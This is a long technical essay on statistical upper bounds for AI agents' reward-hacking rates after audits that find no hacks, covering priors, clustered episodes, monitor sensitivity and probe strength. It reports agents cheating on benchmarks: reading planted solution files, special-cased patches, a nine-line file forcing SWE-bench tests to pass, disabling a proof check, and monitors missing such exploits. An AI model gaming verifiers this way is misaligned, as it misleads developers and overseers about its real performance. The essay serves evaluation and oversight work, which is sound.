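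θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Setting this to 95% and solving for p gives, for small rates and any θ below 95%,

p ≈ ε + (1/n) × ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)

Suppose the target exploit rate in the invented audit is 1 in 100,000. An auditor who was 90% confident beforehand that the rate met the target can claim an upper bound of 0.85 in 10,000. An auditor who was 50% confident gets 3.0 in 10,000, almost the same as the classical rule of three, and one who was only 10% confident gets 5.2 in 10,000. The classical bound is therefore too optimistic for an auditor who had good reason to expect exploits.

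The auditor can also solve the formula for θ. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 after this audit, the developer needs a θ of at least 89%. The auditor then only has to judge whether that much confidence was justified before the first episode, rather than state an exact prior. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes a similar shortcut, in which the analyst asks the expert only whether certain borderline priors are plausible.

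The worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed. The prior that gives the highest upper bound does not give the highest expected rate or the lowest chance of a future without failures, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it for another purpose gives results that are too optimistic. For this reason, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe the method's conservatism as relative. They add that its priors, which allow only a few exact rates, do not describe what the assessor believes. As the assessor states more beliefs, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

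Winkler and colleagues would presumably object that a worst-case prior is still not candid. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that a full prior would not be candid either, because people judge probabilities well only where they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Auditors get some feedback when training exposes a hack they missed, but almost none about rates of one in a million, which are the rates the answer depends on.

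### Borrowing from earlier audits

For software, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing a prior on the record of similar products from the same organisation, or on the known share of faults that a verification step catches. The closest equivalent for an environment is a set of earlier audits that used the same probing policy on environments from the same vendor with the same kind of verifier. An auditor can fit a hierarchical model to these audits, treating each pool's exploit rate as a draw from a common distribution, and use the estimated distribution as the prior for the new pool. With only a few earlier pools, the estimated distribution should stay wide.

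Earlier audits can also limit the prior probability that the exploit rate is exactly zero. In the verifier-hardening study described earlier, attackers hacked 22% of the tasks. For a new task from the same source, the prior probability of no exploit should therefore be at most about 78%, and lower if the attackers missed some exploits. With a log-uniform prior over nonzero rates for the other 22%, 20 episodes without a hack would raise the probability of no exploit only from 78% to about 79%.

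Strigini and Povyakalo note that a long run without a failure does not prove that a past product was free of faults. They suggest putting the lump of prior probability at a very low failure rate instead of at zero. An auditor should do the same when the only evidence for an environment is an earlier clean audit.

A prior borrowed from old environments fails when the new ones differ in a way that affects the policy's behaviour. A prior built on the games where three models never opened the planted solution file would have been badly wrong for the games where the same models exploited a bug. Changing the probing policy can make the prior just as wrong, as the gap between Rajan's two attackers shows. An archive of only the audits that vendors chose to publish will produce a prior that is too favourable. And if a vendor fixes every kind of exploit that auditors have reported, the exploits in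 its next batch will tend to be the kinds that auditors don't find.

Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this kind of transfer, for a vehicle that moves to a new city or receives new software. Their formula also applies to two pools of environments. Suppose an auditor was 90% confident that pool A met the target of 1 in 100,000, and then saw 10,000 clean episodes there. If the auditor is 99% sure that pool B is no worse than A, the worst-case bound for B is 1.1 in 10,000 before any episodes run there. If the auditor is only 90% sure, there is no 95% bound for B without testing it. About 3,500 clean episodes in B would then support a bound of 3 in 10,000, which is roughly a third of the number of episodes the rule of three requires. More clean episodes in A cannot replace them, because clean episodes in A are just as likely when only A is sound as when both pools are.

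## Adjusting the bound for episodes that are not independent

The bounds so far have treated the invented audit as 10,000 independent episodes, but the auditor drew only 500 environments and ran each 20 times. If 19 episodes in an environment have been clean, the 20th probably will be too, so it carries less information than an episode in a new environment. Treating the episodes as independent can make the bound 20 times too low in this audit, and the error can be much larger if the environments came from a few templates.

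### Sources of dependence

The same exploits are available in every episode of an environment. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, but in every run of one task from another collection. An auditor who ran that task 20 times would have learned little more than from running it once.

Environments can also share flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code and write an exploit for it. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and these fell into eight recurring classes. Most affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tests run in the same container as the model's patch, so a patch can add a nine-line file that the test program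 loads automatically, which changes every test result to a pass. The exploit for AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, worked on all the tasks in one subset.

Other evidence points to flaws in individual tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the 3,632 hacked episodes that the verifier-hardening study also reports. It confirmed 331 of the 1,860 tasks as hackable and found that the exploits were specific to each task. For Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Bercovich and colleagues gave models the ordinary task plus an instruction to look for ways around the verifier, and confirmed 14 tasks as hackable. Wang and colleagues' BenchJack agent studied the evaluation code first and found an exploit that worked on nearly all 89 tasks. How hacks cluster therefore depends on the attacker as well as on the environments.

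The hypothetical audit also used one model with one prompt. If that model doesn't know a certain exploit, or the prompt discourages it, all 10,000 episodes will be free of it for the same reason. The bound can still be valid for that probing policy, but the audit is only one sample for any wider claim about models or prompts.

One episode can affect the next, for example by leaving files behind. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies a model of this dependence in which λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals the overall failure rate, the episodes are independent. If λ is 1, every episode has the same outcome, so 10,000 clean episodes count as one, and the 95% bound is 95%. For values of λ between these, the bound after n clean episodes is roughly 3/n divided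 by 1 − λ, so a λ of 0.9 would raise the bound for the invented audit from 0.03% to 0.3%.

Salako and Zhao also let an assessor state a probability that the tests are positively dependent. Under their worst-case formula, a long enough clean record lowers confidence in the software, because such a record is more probable under strong dependence than under a low failure rate. They consider independence a reasonable assumption when the software and its surroundings reset between tests. An auditor can arrange this by starting every episode from a fresh copy of the environment, and the rest of this section assumes that the auditor does so.

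### The lowest and highest possible bounds

If the policy hacks at the same rate p in every environment, the 20 episodes in an environment are as informative as 20 episodes in different environments, and the bound is the usual 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

If the policy always hacks in some environments and never in the others, the exploit rate p is the fraction of environments where it hacks. The first episode in each environment reveals which kind it is, and the other 19 add no information. The probability of a clean audit is therefore (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/500, or 0.6%.

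No other pattern gives a higher bound. Let q be the policy's rate in a randomly drawn environment, so that q averages p over the pool. The chance that k episodes there are all clean is (1 − q)ᵏ. Plotted against q, this is a convex curve that falls from 1 at q = 0 to 0 at q = 1. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between its ends, which here is 1 − q. Therefore

(1 − q)ᵏ ≤ 1 − q

and the average of the left side over all environments is at most 1 − p. Convexity also gives a lower limit, because the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). So the average is at least (1 − p)ᵏ. For m environments drawn independently,

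(1 − p)ᵏᵐ ≤ probability of a clean audit ≤ (1 − p)ᵐ

With m = 500, the right-hand side is below 5% for any p above 0.6%. The auditor can therefore claim an exploit rate of at most 0.6% without assuming anything about how rates vary between environments. Auditors normally draw environments without replacement, which makes this claim slightly more conservative.

The auditor could also get the same result by keeping only the first episode in each environment, which would leave 500 independent episodes, each with probability p of a hack. The other 9,500 episodes can lower the bound only if the auditor knows something about how the rates vary.

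This is a strong reason to spread episodes over more environments. Five episodes in each of 2,000 environments would give an assumption-free bound of 0.15%, and one in each of 10,000 would give 0.03%. Repeated episodes are still useful for finding exploits that the policy uses only occasionally, which matters for estimating the hackable share.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Statisticians describe the cases between these limits with the intraclass correlation r. For hacks within environments, it is the variance of q divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if every environment has the same rate and 1 if the policy hacks always or never. If c is the probability that a second episode in an environment is a hack, given that the first one was, then

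r = (c − p) / (1 − p)

When hacks are rare, r is therefore almost equal to c. An r of 0.3 means that after one hack, another episode in the same environment has about a 30% chance of being a hack too.

Survey statisticians use r to calculate the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. With k observations per cluster, the design effect is 1 + (k − 1)r. *Assessing the burden of dengue among household members in Alaminos, Laguna* enrolled about three people per household and assumed an r of 0.4, which gives a design effect of 1.8. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would provide as much information.

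With k = 20 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. The effective sample size of the invented audit is 10,000/6.7, or about 1,490 episodes, and the bound is 3/1,490, or 0.20%.

A beta-binomial model gives a different answer for the same r. It assumes that the rates q follow a beta distribution, the family used earlier for priors, and that hacks within an environment then occur independently at its rate. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, r is 1/(a + b + 1), so an r of 0.3 means that a + b is 2.33. The probability of k clean episodes in one environment is

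b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

The auditor raises this to the power 500 and solves for the a that makes the result 5%, with b set to 2.33 − a. The solution is a = 0.0024, which gives an exploit rate a/(a + b) of 0.10%, half the design-effect bound.

The two methods differ because the design effect describes the variance of the number of hacks, while the bound depends only on the chance that there are none. An environment with 15 hacks adds far more to the variance than one with a single hack, but either one is enough to stop the audit from being clean. Even for a fixed r, the chance of a clean audit depends on how the rates are distributed:

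| Pattern of rates across environments | r | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 0 | 0.03% |
| A few environments always hacked, the rest at one very low rate | 0.3 | 0.04% |
| Beta distribution | 0.3 | 0.10% |
| About 30% in a few environments, zero elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.18% |
| Design effect, no pattern specified | 0.3 | 0.20% |
| Always or never hacked | 1 | 0.60% |

Among patterns with an r of 0.3, the second is the most favourable and the fourth is the least. The design-effect bound is slightly higher than the bounds for both, as it generally is when hacks are rare. The chance of at least one hack in an environment can't be smaller than the square of the mean number of hacks divided by the mean of the squared number. For rare hacks, this ratio is about kp divided by the design effect, which is the chance the design-effect method assumes. An auditor who trusts a value of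 r but not the beta distribution should therefore use the design effect.

### Why a clean audit cannot supply r

The auditor can't estimate r from a clean audit, because r measures how often one hack is accompanied by another in the same environment, and a clean audit contains no hacks.

The usual formulas for dependent data fail when no exploits are observed. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for evaluations with related questions, and found them up to three times as large as naive ones on real benchmarks. The formula sums the products of deviations from the mean for each pair of scores in a cluster. When every score is zero, every deviation is zero, and so is the standard error. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters from the data, also gives an estimate of zero for every resample.

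Under the US *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017), analysts use the raw sample size when there are no events, because the effective sample size is undefined, and flag the estimate for review. In the invented audit, they would count all 10,000 episodes as independent, which is the most optimistic choice available, and rely on the reviewer to notice if the resulting bound is too low.

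For independent questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either Wilson's interval, an approximate method for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Unlike the textbook interval, both give a positive upper bound when the count is zero. For clustered questions, the paper uses a beta-binomial model with a uniform prior on the overall rate and a second prior on how much the clusters differ. This model can be fitted to data that are all zeros, and for the invented audit it gives a 95% credible bound of about 0.34%.

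However, in that calculation r comes almost entirely from the second prior. The median of r rises from about 0.59 before the audit to 0.74 afterwards, even though no hacks were observed, because a clean audit is more likely when hacks are concentrated in a few environments. The result is a reasonable default as long as the auditor discloses the prior.

More elaborate models have the same limitation. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend multilevel Bayesian models, which share information between related groups of results and can work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that these models gave more stable estimates than the cluster bootstrap on an agent benchmark. But they use differences in the outcomes to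 estimate how much environments vary, so if all the outcomes are the same, the bound depends on the priors.

### Borrowing r from other data

The auditor can instead take r from an earlier audit that did find hacks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this approach on ordinary benchmark scores. Correlations estimated from part of the data typically predicted the spread of scores in the rest to within a few percent, once the calculation included how the problems were sampled. But the correlation varied between AI systems on the same benchmark, so the auditor should take r from an audit of a similar policy.

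Terminal Wrench allows a rough estimate of r for hacks. Three models, instructed to look for exploits, hacked in 58% of the 6,289 episodes on its hackable tasks. If they hacked at that rate in each of the 331 hackable tasks and never in the other 1,529, r would be about 0.53, and the bound for the invented audit would be 0.33%. Variation in the hack rate among the hackable tasks would make r higher. If a developer has already fixed the exploits that the policy used often, r would be lower, because the remaining exploits are probably ones it uses rarely.

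Medical researchers sometimes use a conventional correlation when a study doesn't report one. The protocol *Glycaemic control for patients with severe acute brain injury* assumes 0.1, while the dengue researchers describe values above 0.4 as uncommon in practice. For the invented audit, correlations of 0.1 and 0.4 would give bounds of 0.09% and 0.26%. Neither correlation is justified for reward hacks, because one flaw can make the policy cheat every time. Without relevant earlier audits, an auditor should report 0.6%.

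### Environments built from a few templates

The 0.6% figure assumes that the auditor drew the environments independently. Suppose instead that a vendor has many templates, and the auditor picks 12 at random and tests 500 environments built from them. SWE-bench Verified has a similar structure, with 500 tasks from 12 software repositories. If an exploit is part of a template, every environment built from that template will have it, and the audit may contain only 12 independent observations. The convexity argument also applies to templates, and gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%.

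How far the correct bound falls below that figure depends on how similar the environments from one template are. Qiu measured a correlation of 0.74 between maths problems made from the same template, but only about 0.04 between SWE-bench tasks from the same repository. Both correlations are for whether models solved the problems, so they are only a rough guide to hacking. If each environment counts as one observation, the 500 environments are equivalent to about 16 independent ones at the higher correlation, for a bound of 17%, and about 200 at the lower one, for a bound of 1.5%.

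With so few clusters, standard methods can badly understate uncertainty. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from only 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Some guidance is to withhold the result altogether. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and Parker and colleagues require at least 30 observations.

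Shared templates don't always raise the bound. Suppose all 20,000 environments in the developer's pool come from 12 templates, and the auditor draws 500 environments at random from the whole pool. The draws are still random, so the bound for the pool remains 0.6%. It rises only if the developer makes a claim about templates outside the pool, such as those the vendor will write next year. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for benchmark scores, separating accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty about the second is larger.

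### Choosing the unit to count

The auditor should first write down which environments the claim covers, and then what they drew at random from that population. The unit is the environment if they drew environments directly, or the template if they drew templates first and then environments within them. The assumption-free bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), where m is the number of clean units.

| The claim covers | The auditor drew | Units (m) | 95% bound |
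|---|---|---|---|
| The pool of 20,000 environments | 500 environments, 20 episodes each | 500 | 0.60% |
| The pool of 20,000 environments | 10,000 environments, one episode each | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| All of a vendor's templates | 12 templates, 500 environments in total | 12 | 22% |
| A range of possible prompts | One prompt | 1 | 95% |

When templates differ in size, the auditor should select each one with probability proportional to the number of environments it produces. Otherwise, the average over templates differs from the average over environments. In Qiu's SWE-bench experiment, giving every eligible repository the same chance of selection lowered average scores by three to four percentage points.

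Two templates from the same vendor may have different names but use the same scoring code or the same instructions for a grading model. Zhong and colleagues maintain a pool of repairs for use across tasks, which saves work only if flaws recur. An auditor should check what code the sampled templates share and count two templates as one unit if they are always sampled together. This can quickly leave too few units for a useful claim, since a bound of 5% requires 59 clean units and a bound of 1% requires 299.

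An auditor with a well-supported value of r can report a second, lower figure next to the assumption-free one and say where r came from. A value of r estimated within environments does not help with the last row of the table, because running more episodes with one prompt does not show how much the exploit rate varies between prompts.

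## Adjusting the bound for weak probing and missed hacks

The bounds so far don't account for hacks that the auditor may have missed, or for exploits that the probing policy may never have tried but another model would use. An auditor who knows what fraction of hacks get noticed can correct for the missed ones by dividing the bound by that fraction. There is no such correction for exploits that the policy never tried.

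### Dividing by sensitivity

Let s be the sensitivity of the audit to a hack, the probability that the auditor notices one when it happens. An episode then leads to a flag with probability sp instead of p. After n independent episodes without a flag, the rule of three limits sp to 3/n, and therefore

p ≤ 3/(sn)

With a sensitivity of 60%, the hypothetical audit's bound rises from 0.03% to 0.05%. Its 10,000 episodes give the same bound as 6,000 with perfect detection, and the auditor would need about 16,700 episodes at 60% sensitivity to get back to 0.03%.

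In this formula, s is the share of hacks that the whole audit procedure catches. If a monitoring model flags 80% of hacks and a human reviewer upholds 75% of those flags, s is 60%. False alarms don't enter the formula, because in a clean audit the reviewer has cleared them all. But a reviewer who clears flags too readily will also clear some real hacks, which lowers s.

The effect of missed hacks on the assumption-free bound of 0.6%, which allowed for any pattern of hacks across environments, depends on whether the misses are independent. If the monitor has an independent 60% chance of catching each hack, an environment where the policy always hacks produces 20 hacks, and the chance of missing all of them is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. The bound stays at 0.6%. If the monitor instead recognises 60% of exploits every time and never recognises the others, it catches all 20 hacks or none,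 and the bound rises to 1.0%. The second case seems more likely, since a monitor that accepts one special-cased patch as honest work will probably accept the next one too, so dividing by s is safer.

### How veterinarians correct for imperfect tests

Veterinary authorities have the same problem when they want to declare a region free of a disease. Absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal (*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). Instead, they pick a design prevalence, the lowest share of infected animals or herds that the survey should be able to detect, and test enough of them that at least one positive result is very likely if the disease is that common. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists the usual sample-size formulas for this, all of which allow for a test that misses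 some infections. *Assessing the value of PCR assays in oral fluid samples* applies one of them, the Cannon formula, to pig barns.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* gives a worked case for a viral disease of cattle. It sets the design prevalence at 3.5% of herds and the sensitivity of the blood test at 80%, so a randomly chosen herd tests positive with probability 0.8 × 0.035, or 2.8%. The planning formula for a zero count then gives

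n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.028) = 105.5

which rounds up to the 106 herds in the report. A perfect test would need only 85.

Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, extended the approach to evidence that does not come from a single random survey. They describe each part of a surveillance system as a scenario tree, whose branches are the steps that must all happen for an infection to be detected, and use the tree to estimate that part's sensitivity. An auditor can draw the same kind of tree for a hack. The log has to record the relevant action, the monitor has to read that part of the log and flag it, and the reviewer has to agree. The sensitivity is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

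### Measuring sensitivity with planted exploits

An auditor can't estimate s from a clean audit, because it contains no known hacks for the monitor to catch or miss. The auditor needs episodes with hacks that were confirmed by some means other than the monitor.

Hack-verifiable environments, such as the text games with planted solution files, provide them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the idea to 89 command-line tasks. Each task was given an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests, with a note saying that nobody should explore it. Software logs every access to the planted files. A script makes these changes to any task in the same format, so an auditor could convert part of a pool with little effort. The auditor would then run episodes there, hide the access log from the monitor, and count how many of the logged hacks the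 monitor flags.

That count has its own sampling error. Suppose the monitor flags 60 of 100 known hacks. To keep 95% confidence overall, the auditor can allow each of the two bounds a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The lower bound on s is then about 50%, and the upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.037%. Dividing the second by the first gives an upper bound of 0.074% on the exploit rate. Dividing 0.03% by 0.6 would understate the uncertainty because it ignores the sampling error in s.

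Without planted exploits, the auditor can only compare one detector with another. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checks held-out tests, language-model judges and the detection of edited test files against human review. Rajan's study shows how much a detector's estimated sensitivity can depend on which reviewer is taken as correct. Of 169 training solutions that behaved differently from the accepted fix on a case described in the task, one model reviewer judged 60 wrong. A second reviewer agreed on 56 of these and judged 32 others wrong. If the second reviewer is right about all 88, the first has a sensitivity of 64%. If the first is right, the second has a sensitivity of 93% and raised 32 false alarms. No person labelled the cases, so the true figures are unknown.

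A sensitivity measured on planted exploits may also be too high for unknown ones. For example, a monitor might catch nearly every read of a file in a folder named "admin", which leaves an obvious trace, but miss most patches that work only for the tested inputs, because they look like ordinary code. The blood test for lumpy skin disease had a sensitivity of 83% under experimental conditions but 59% in a first field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials gave 75–80%, so the report uses 80%, but at 59% the survey would have needed 144 herds instead of 106.

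Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their hack rates on the terminal tasks are lower bounds, because an agent that gets the reward by some route outside the planted folder is counted as honest. If the monitor cannot recognise an exploit at all, the sensitivity s for that exploit is zero, and no number of clean episodes will bound how often the policy uses it. An auditor can reduce this risk by planting several kinds of exploit, including some that the monitor's developers did not know about, and calculating the bound with the lowest sensitivity found. The bound still covers only exploits that resemble the planted ones.

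### Exploits the probing policy never tried

Even a perfect monitor records no hacks if the policy doesn't look for exploits. In one experiment with the text games, Roth and colleagues hid a file containing the answer to a word puzzle at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times per level. When the prompt gave the file's location, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 read it every time. At the next level, they had to list their home directory to find it, and neither model ever read it at that level or any harder one.

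Rajan's audit shows the same effect for exploits that nobody planted. The attacking model received the description of a bug, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the accepted fix, which it was told not to reproduce. It could propose up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran those in which it expressed enough confidence. The audit then compared each passing patch with the accepted fix on further inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 11 of 49 tasks, which left 38 apparently clean. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same prompt, found them in 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs. Even if those included all 11 earlier ones, at least 17 of the 38 apparently clean tasks were hackable.

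The same study contains a true zero count. Rajan gave an AI agent an hour on each task of Terminal-Bench-Science, a science benchmark where programs grade outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Rajan told the agent to work out how the grader behaved, build an imitation of it and try at least three families of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. Its attacks failed on all 61 tasks that finished. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 4.8% on the exploit rate.

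Rajan then tested the graders without any attacker. A program corrupted the reference outputs in known ways, such as rescaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing numbers with invalid values, and submitted the results. Of 40 graders, 5 accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only each table's row count and minimum value, so it gave full reward when the locations of the optima were missing. The agent had finished four of the five tasks that used these graders and scored zero on all four.

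The two results are consistent because the 4.8% bounds only how often this agent would succeed on tasks like these with one attempt per task. The share of tasks whose graders accept wrong answers can be higher, and it was 12.5% in the second test.

Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat when nobody asks them to. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest figure as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough because each scenario was repeated only five times, but sampling error can't explain a nearly eightyfold spread. If a model hacked in 0.8%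 of episodes in an environment, the chance of seeing no hacks in 20 episodes would be 85%. At a rate of 62.8%, the chance would be about 3 in a billion.

One sentence in the prompt can affect the exploit rate as much as the choice of model. In the terminal tasks with the planted folder, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 30 of 87 runs with the ordinary prompt. When Roth and colleagues told it not to access files with solutions or tests, it opened them in none of 89 runs. Zero in 89 runs gives an upper bound of 3.3%, about a tenth of the rate observed without that sentence.

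What a model has seen earlier also affects how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments in which agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% cheated.

When two audits disagree, it can be hard to tell whether one missed hacks or tested a policy that hacked less. NIST reviewed logs of models attempting Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and found three cases of GPT-5 using an online solution, one of o3 doing so, and none for at least nine other models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) later tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found that 37% of passes under the ordinary prompt involved cheating. The models, prompts and review methods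 all differed, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the gap.

### How far a bound carries to another policy

An auditor who has tested one policy can draw conclusions about another if the two behave similarly enough. Suppose the probing policy P and the other policy Q run on the same environments with the same verifiers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the model's tokens and the environment's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel when the auditor divides Q's probability for an episode by P's. This leaves the product of the ratios for each token.

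Suppose that no token, in any context, is more than 1.01 times as likely under Q as under P. An episode of 1,000 tokens can then be up to 1.01^1,000 times as likely, which is about 21,000. Adding up the probabilities of all the episodes that are hacks gives the same limit for the exploit rate, so

exploit rate of Q ≤ 21,000 × exploit rate of P

With an upper bound of 0.03% for P, the right-hand side is more than 600%, so the audit gives no information about Q. The limit passes 100% after about 815 tokens.

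This calculation assumes that every token of every hack becomes as much more likely as the rule allows. The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses an average instead. It is the mean, over episodes that Q produces, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

D = average of ln(Q(episode)/P(episode))

With natural logarithms, D is measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as Q produces more episodes that P would rarely produce.

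To get from D to a bound, let p and q be the exploit rates of P and Q, and look first at the episodes in which Q hacks. Averaged over those episodes, the ratio P/Q is p/q, because weighting each episode by its probability under Q cancels the denominator and leaves P's total probability of a hack, divided by q. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of ln(P/Q) is at most ln(p/q), and the average of ln(Q/P) is at least ln(q/p). The same argument for the honest episodes gives at least ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Since a fraction q of Q's episodes are hacks,

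q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

The auditor sets p to its upper bound and finds the largest q that satisfies the inequality. For p = 0.0003 and D = 1, q is about 0.18. A policy 1 nat away from the probing policy could therefore hack in 18% of its episodes, even though the audit supports a bound of 0.03%.

If q is 1, the left side reduces to ln(1/p), which is ln(n/3) under the rule of three. In the invented audit, this is ln 3,333, or 8.1 nats. Any policy more than 8.1 nats away could hack in every episode.

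| Divergence from the probing policy | Highest exploit rate if the audit's bound is 0.03% | Highest exploit rate if the audit's bound is 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 nats | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 nats | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| 1 nat | 18% | 32% |
| 3 nats | 45% | 70% |
| 8.1 nats | 100% | 100% |

For the assumption-free bound of 0.6%, the limit reaches 100% at 5.1 nats.

These figures can't be improved without further assumptions. Consider a policy that runs P repeatedly until it hacks and keeps only that episode. If P hacks once in 3,333 episodes, this new policy always hacks and has a divergence of 8.1 nats from P. Mixing its episodes with P's honest ones in different proportions gives policies that reach the limit at each smaller divergence.

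More detailed knowledge of the two policies can tighten the bound considerably. Suppose each token's probability changes by at most a factor of 1.01 in either direction. Probabilities sum to one, so the increases and decreases nearly cancel, and the divergence per token is at most about half the square of 0.01, or 0.00005 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, the total is at most about 0.05 nats, which limits Q's exploit rate to about 1.6%. The likelihood-ratio argument gave no bound for such a policy. But divergences add up over an episode, so even a small average of 0.001 nats per token reaches 8.1 nats after 8,100 tokens.

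To estimate D, the auditor has to run Q and record the probability that each policy gives to every token. An auditor who can run Q could also audit it directly, which is nearly always a better use of the episodes. With only the old episodes, the auditor can score them under Q and average ln(P/Q), but this reverse divergence gives a much weaker limit. At 1 nat, Q could hack in 63% of episodes. The formulas are mainly useful for showing how small a change in the policy can make a bound irrelevant, including a change caused by training.

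### Strengthening the probe

A bound for one policy carries over poorly to others, so an auditor will want a probing policy that hacks at least as often as any policy the developer cares about. If it does, an audit that finds no hacks also bounds the exploit rates of those policies. The auditor can strengthen the probe in several ways, each of which changes the rate that the audit measures.

The easiest way to strengthen weak probing is to tell the model to look for exploits. The bound then describes a model instructed to cheat, and it covers the ordinary model only if the instruction doesn't reduce hacking. That is usually a reasonable assumption, but prompts sometimes backfire. Kouremetis found that increasingly severe warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four of the 22 models. A model might also refuse an instruction to cheat, and if refusals are why no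 hacks were observed, the result is not evidence about the environments. The auditor should therefore count attempts as well as successes. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* does this for several older models. A prompt forbidding cheating gave the largest share of runs with no attempt, but the remaining attempts succeeded more often than under two of the other prompts.

Showing the verifier to the attacker exposes exploits that are hard to guess. Rajan attacked four recent benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, once with only the information that an agent normally gets and once with the tests as well. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, the blind attack found nothing in 62 tasks, which would give an upper bound of 4.7%. The attacker that had read the tests hacked two of the tasks. In one, it got a false mathematical proof accepted by disabling the proof check. An attacker that has read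 the tests usually knows more than the model in training, so a bound from this kind of audit should err on the high side. But a model that makes many attempts and learns from each reward may still discover some of what the tests contain.

Running more attempts per environment doesn't change the exploit rate per episode, but it is more likely to find exploits that the policy uses only occasionally. If the policy uses an exploit in 5% of episodes, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of finding it. More attempts don't help if the policy never tries the exploit.

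Making tasks harder may also elicit hacking. Roth and colleagues made the text games harder by allowing fewer guesses or scrambling the starting position more, and most models hacked more as difficulty rose. An auditor who does this is sampling from a different set of tasks, so finding no hacks tells us about the original tasks only if they contain the same exploits and the model is less likely to use them there.

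A stronger model is a better probe only if it uses its ability to cheat. The newer model found far more exploits when given Rajan's instruction to look for them, but it may find fewer without such an instruction. Faisal gives cheating rates of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for its successor, Opus 5.5. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, and that more capable models did not do so noticeably more or less often. An auditor who switches to the latest model without also instructing it to find exploits may end up with a weaker probe.

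### Whether a strong attacker overstates the danger

Developers can object that such attackers get help that no model has in training. Rajan's attacker saw part of the accepted fix, and Rajan concedes that a model in training would not. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasn't shown any of the fix, it hacked 32.0% of the tasks on average, compared with 57.8% when it was.

The drop is partly due to the attacker solving the task. Without the excerpt, 31% of its passing patches were the accepted fix, compared with 4% when it could see what to avoid. It could not always tell an exploit from a solution, and for a small bug the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. Its 32.0% without the excerpt is still higher than the weaker model's 22.4% with it, so the excerpt doesn't explain the whole difference between the two attackers.

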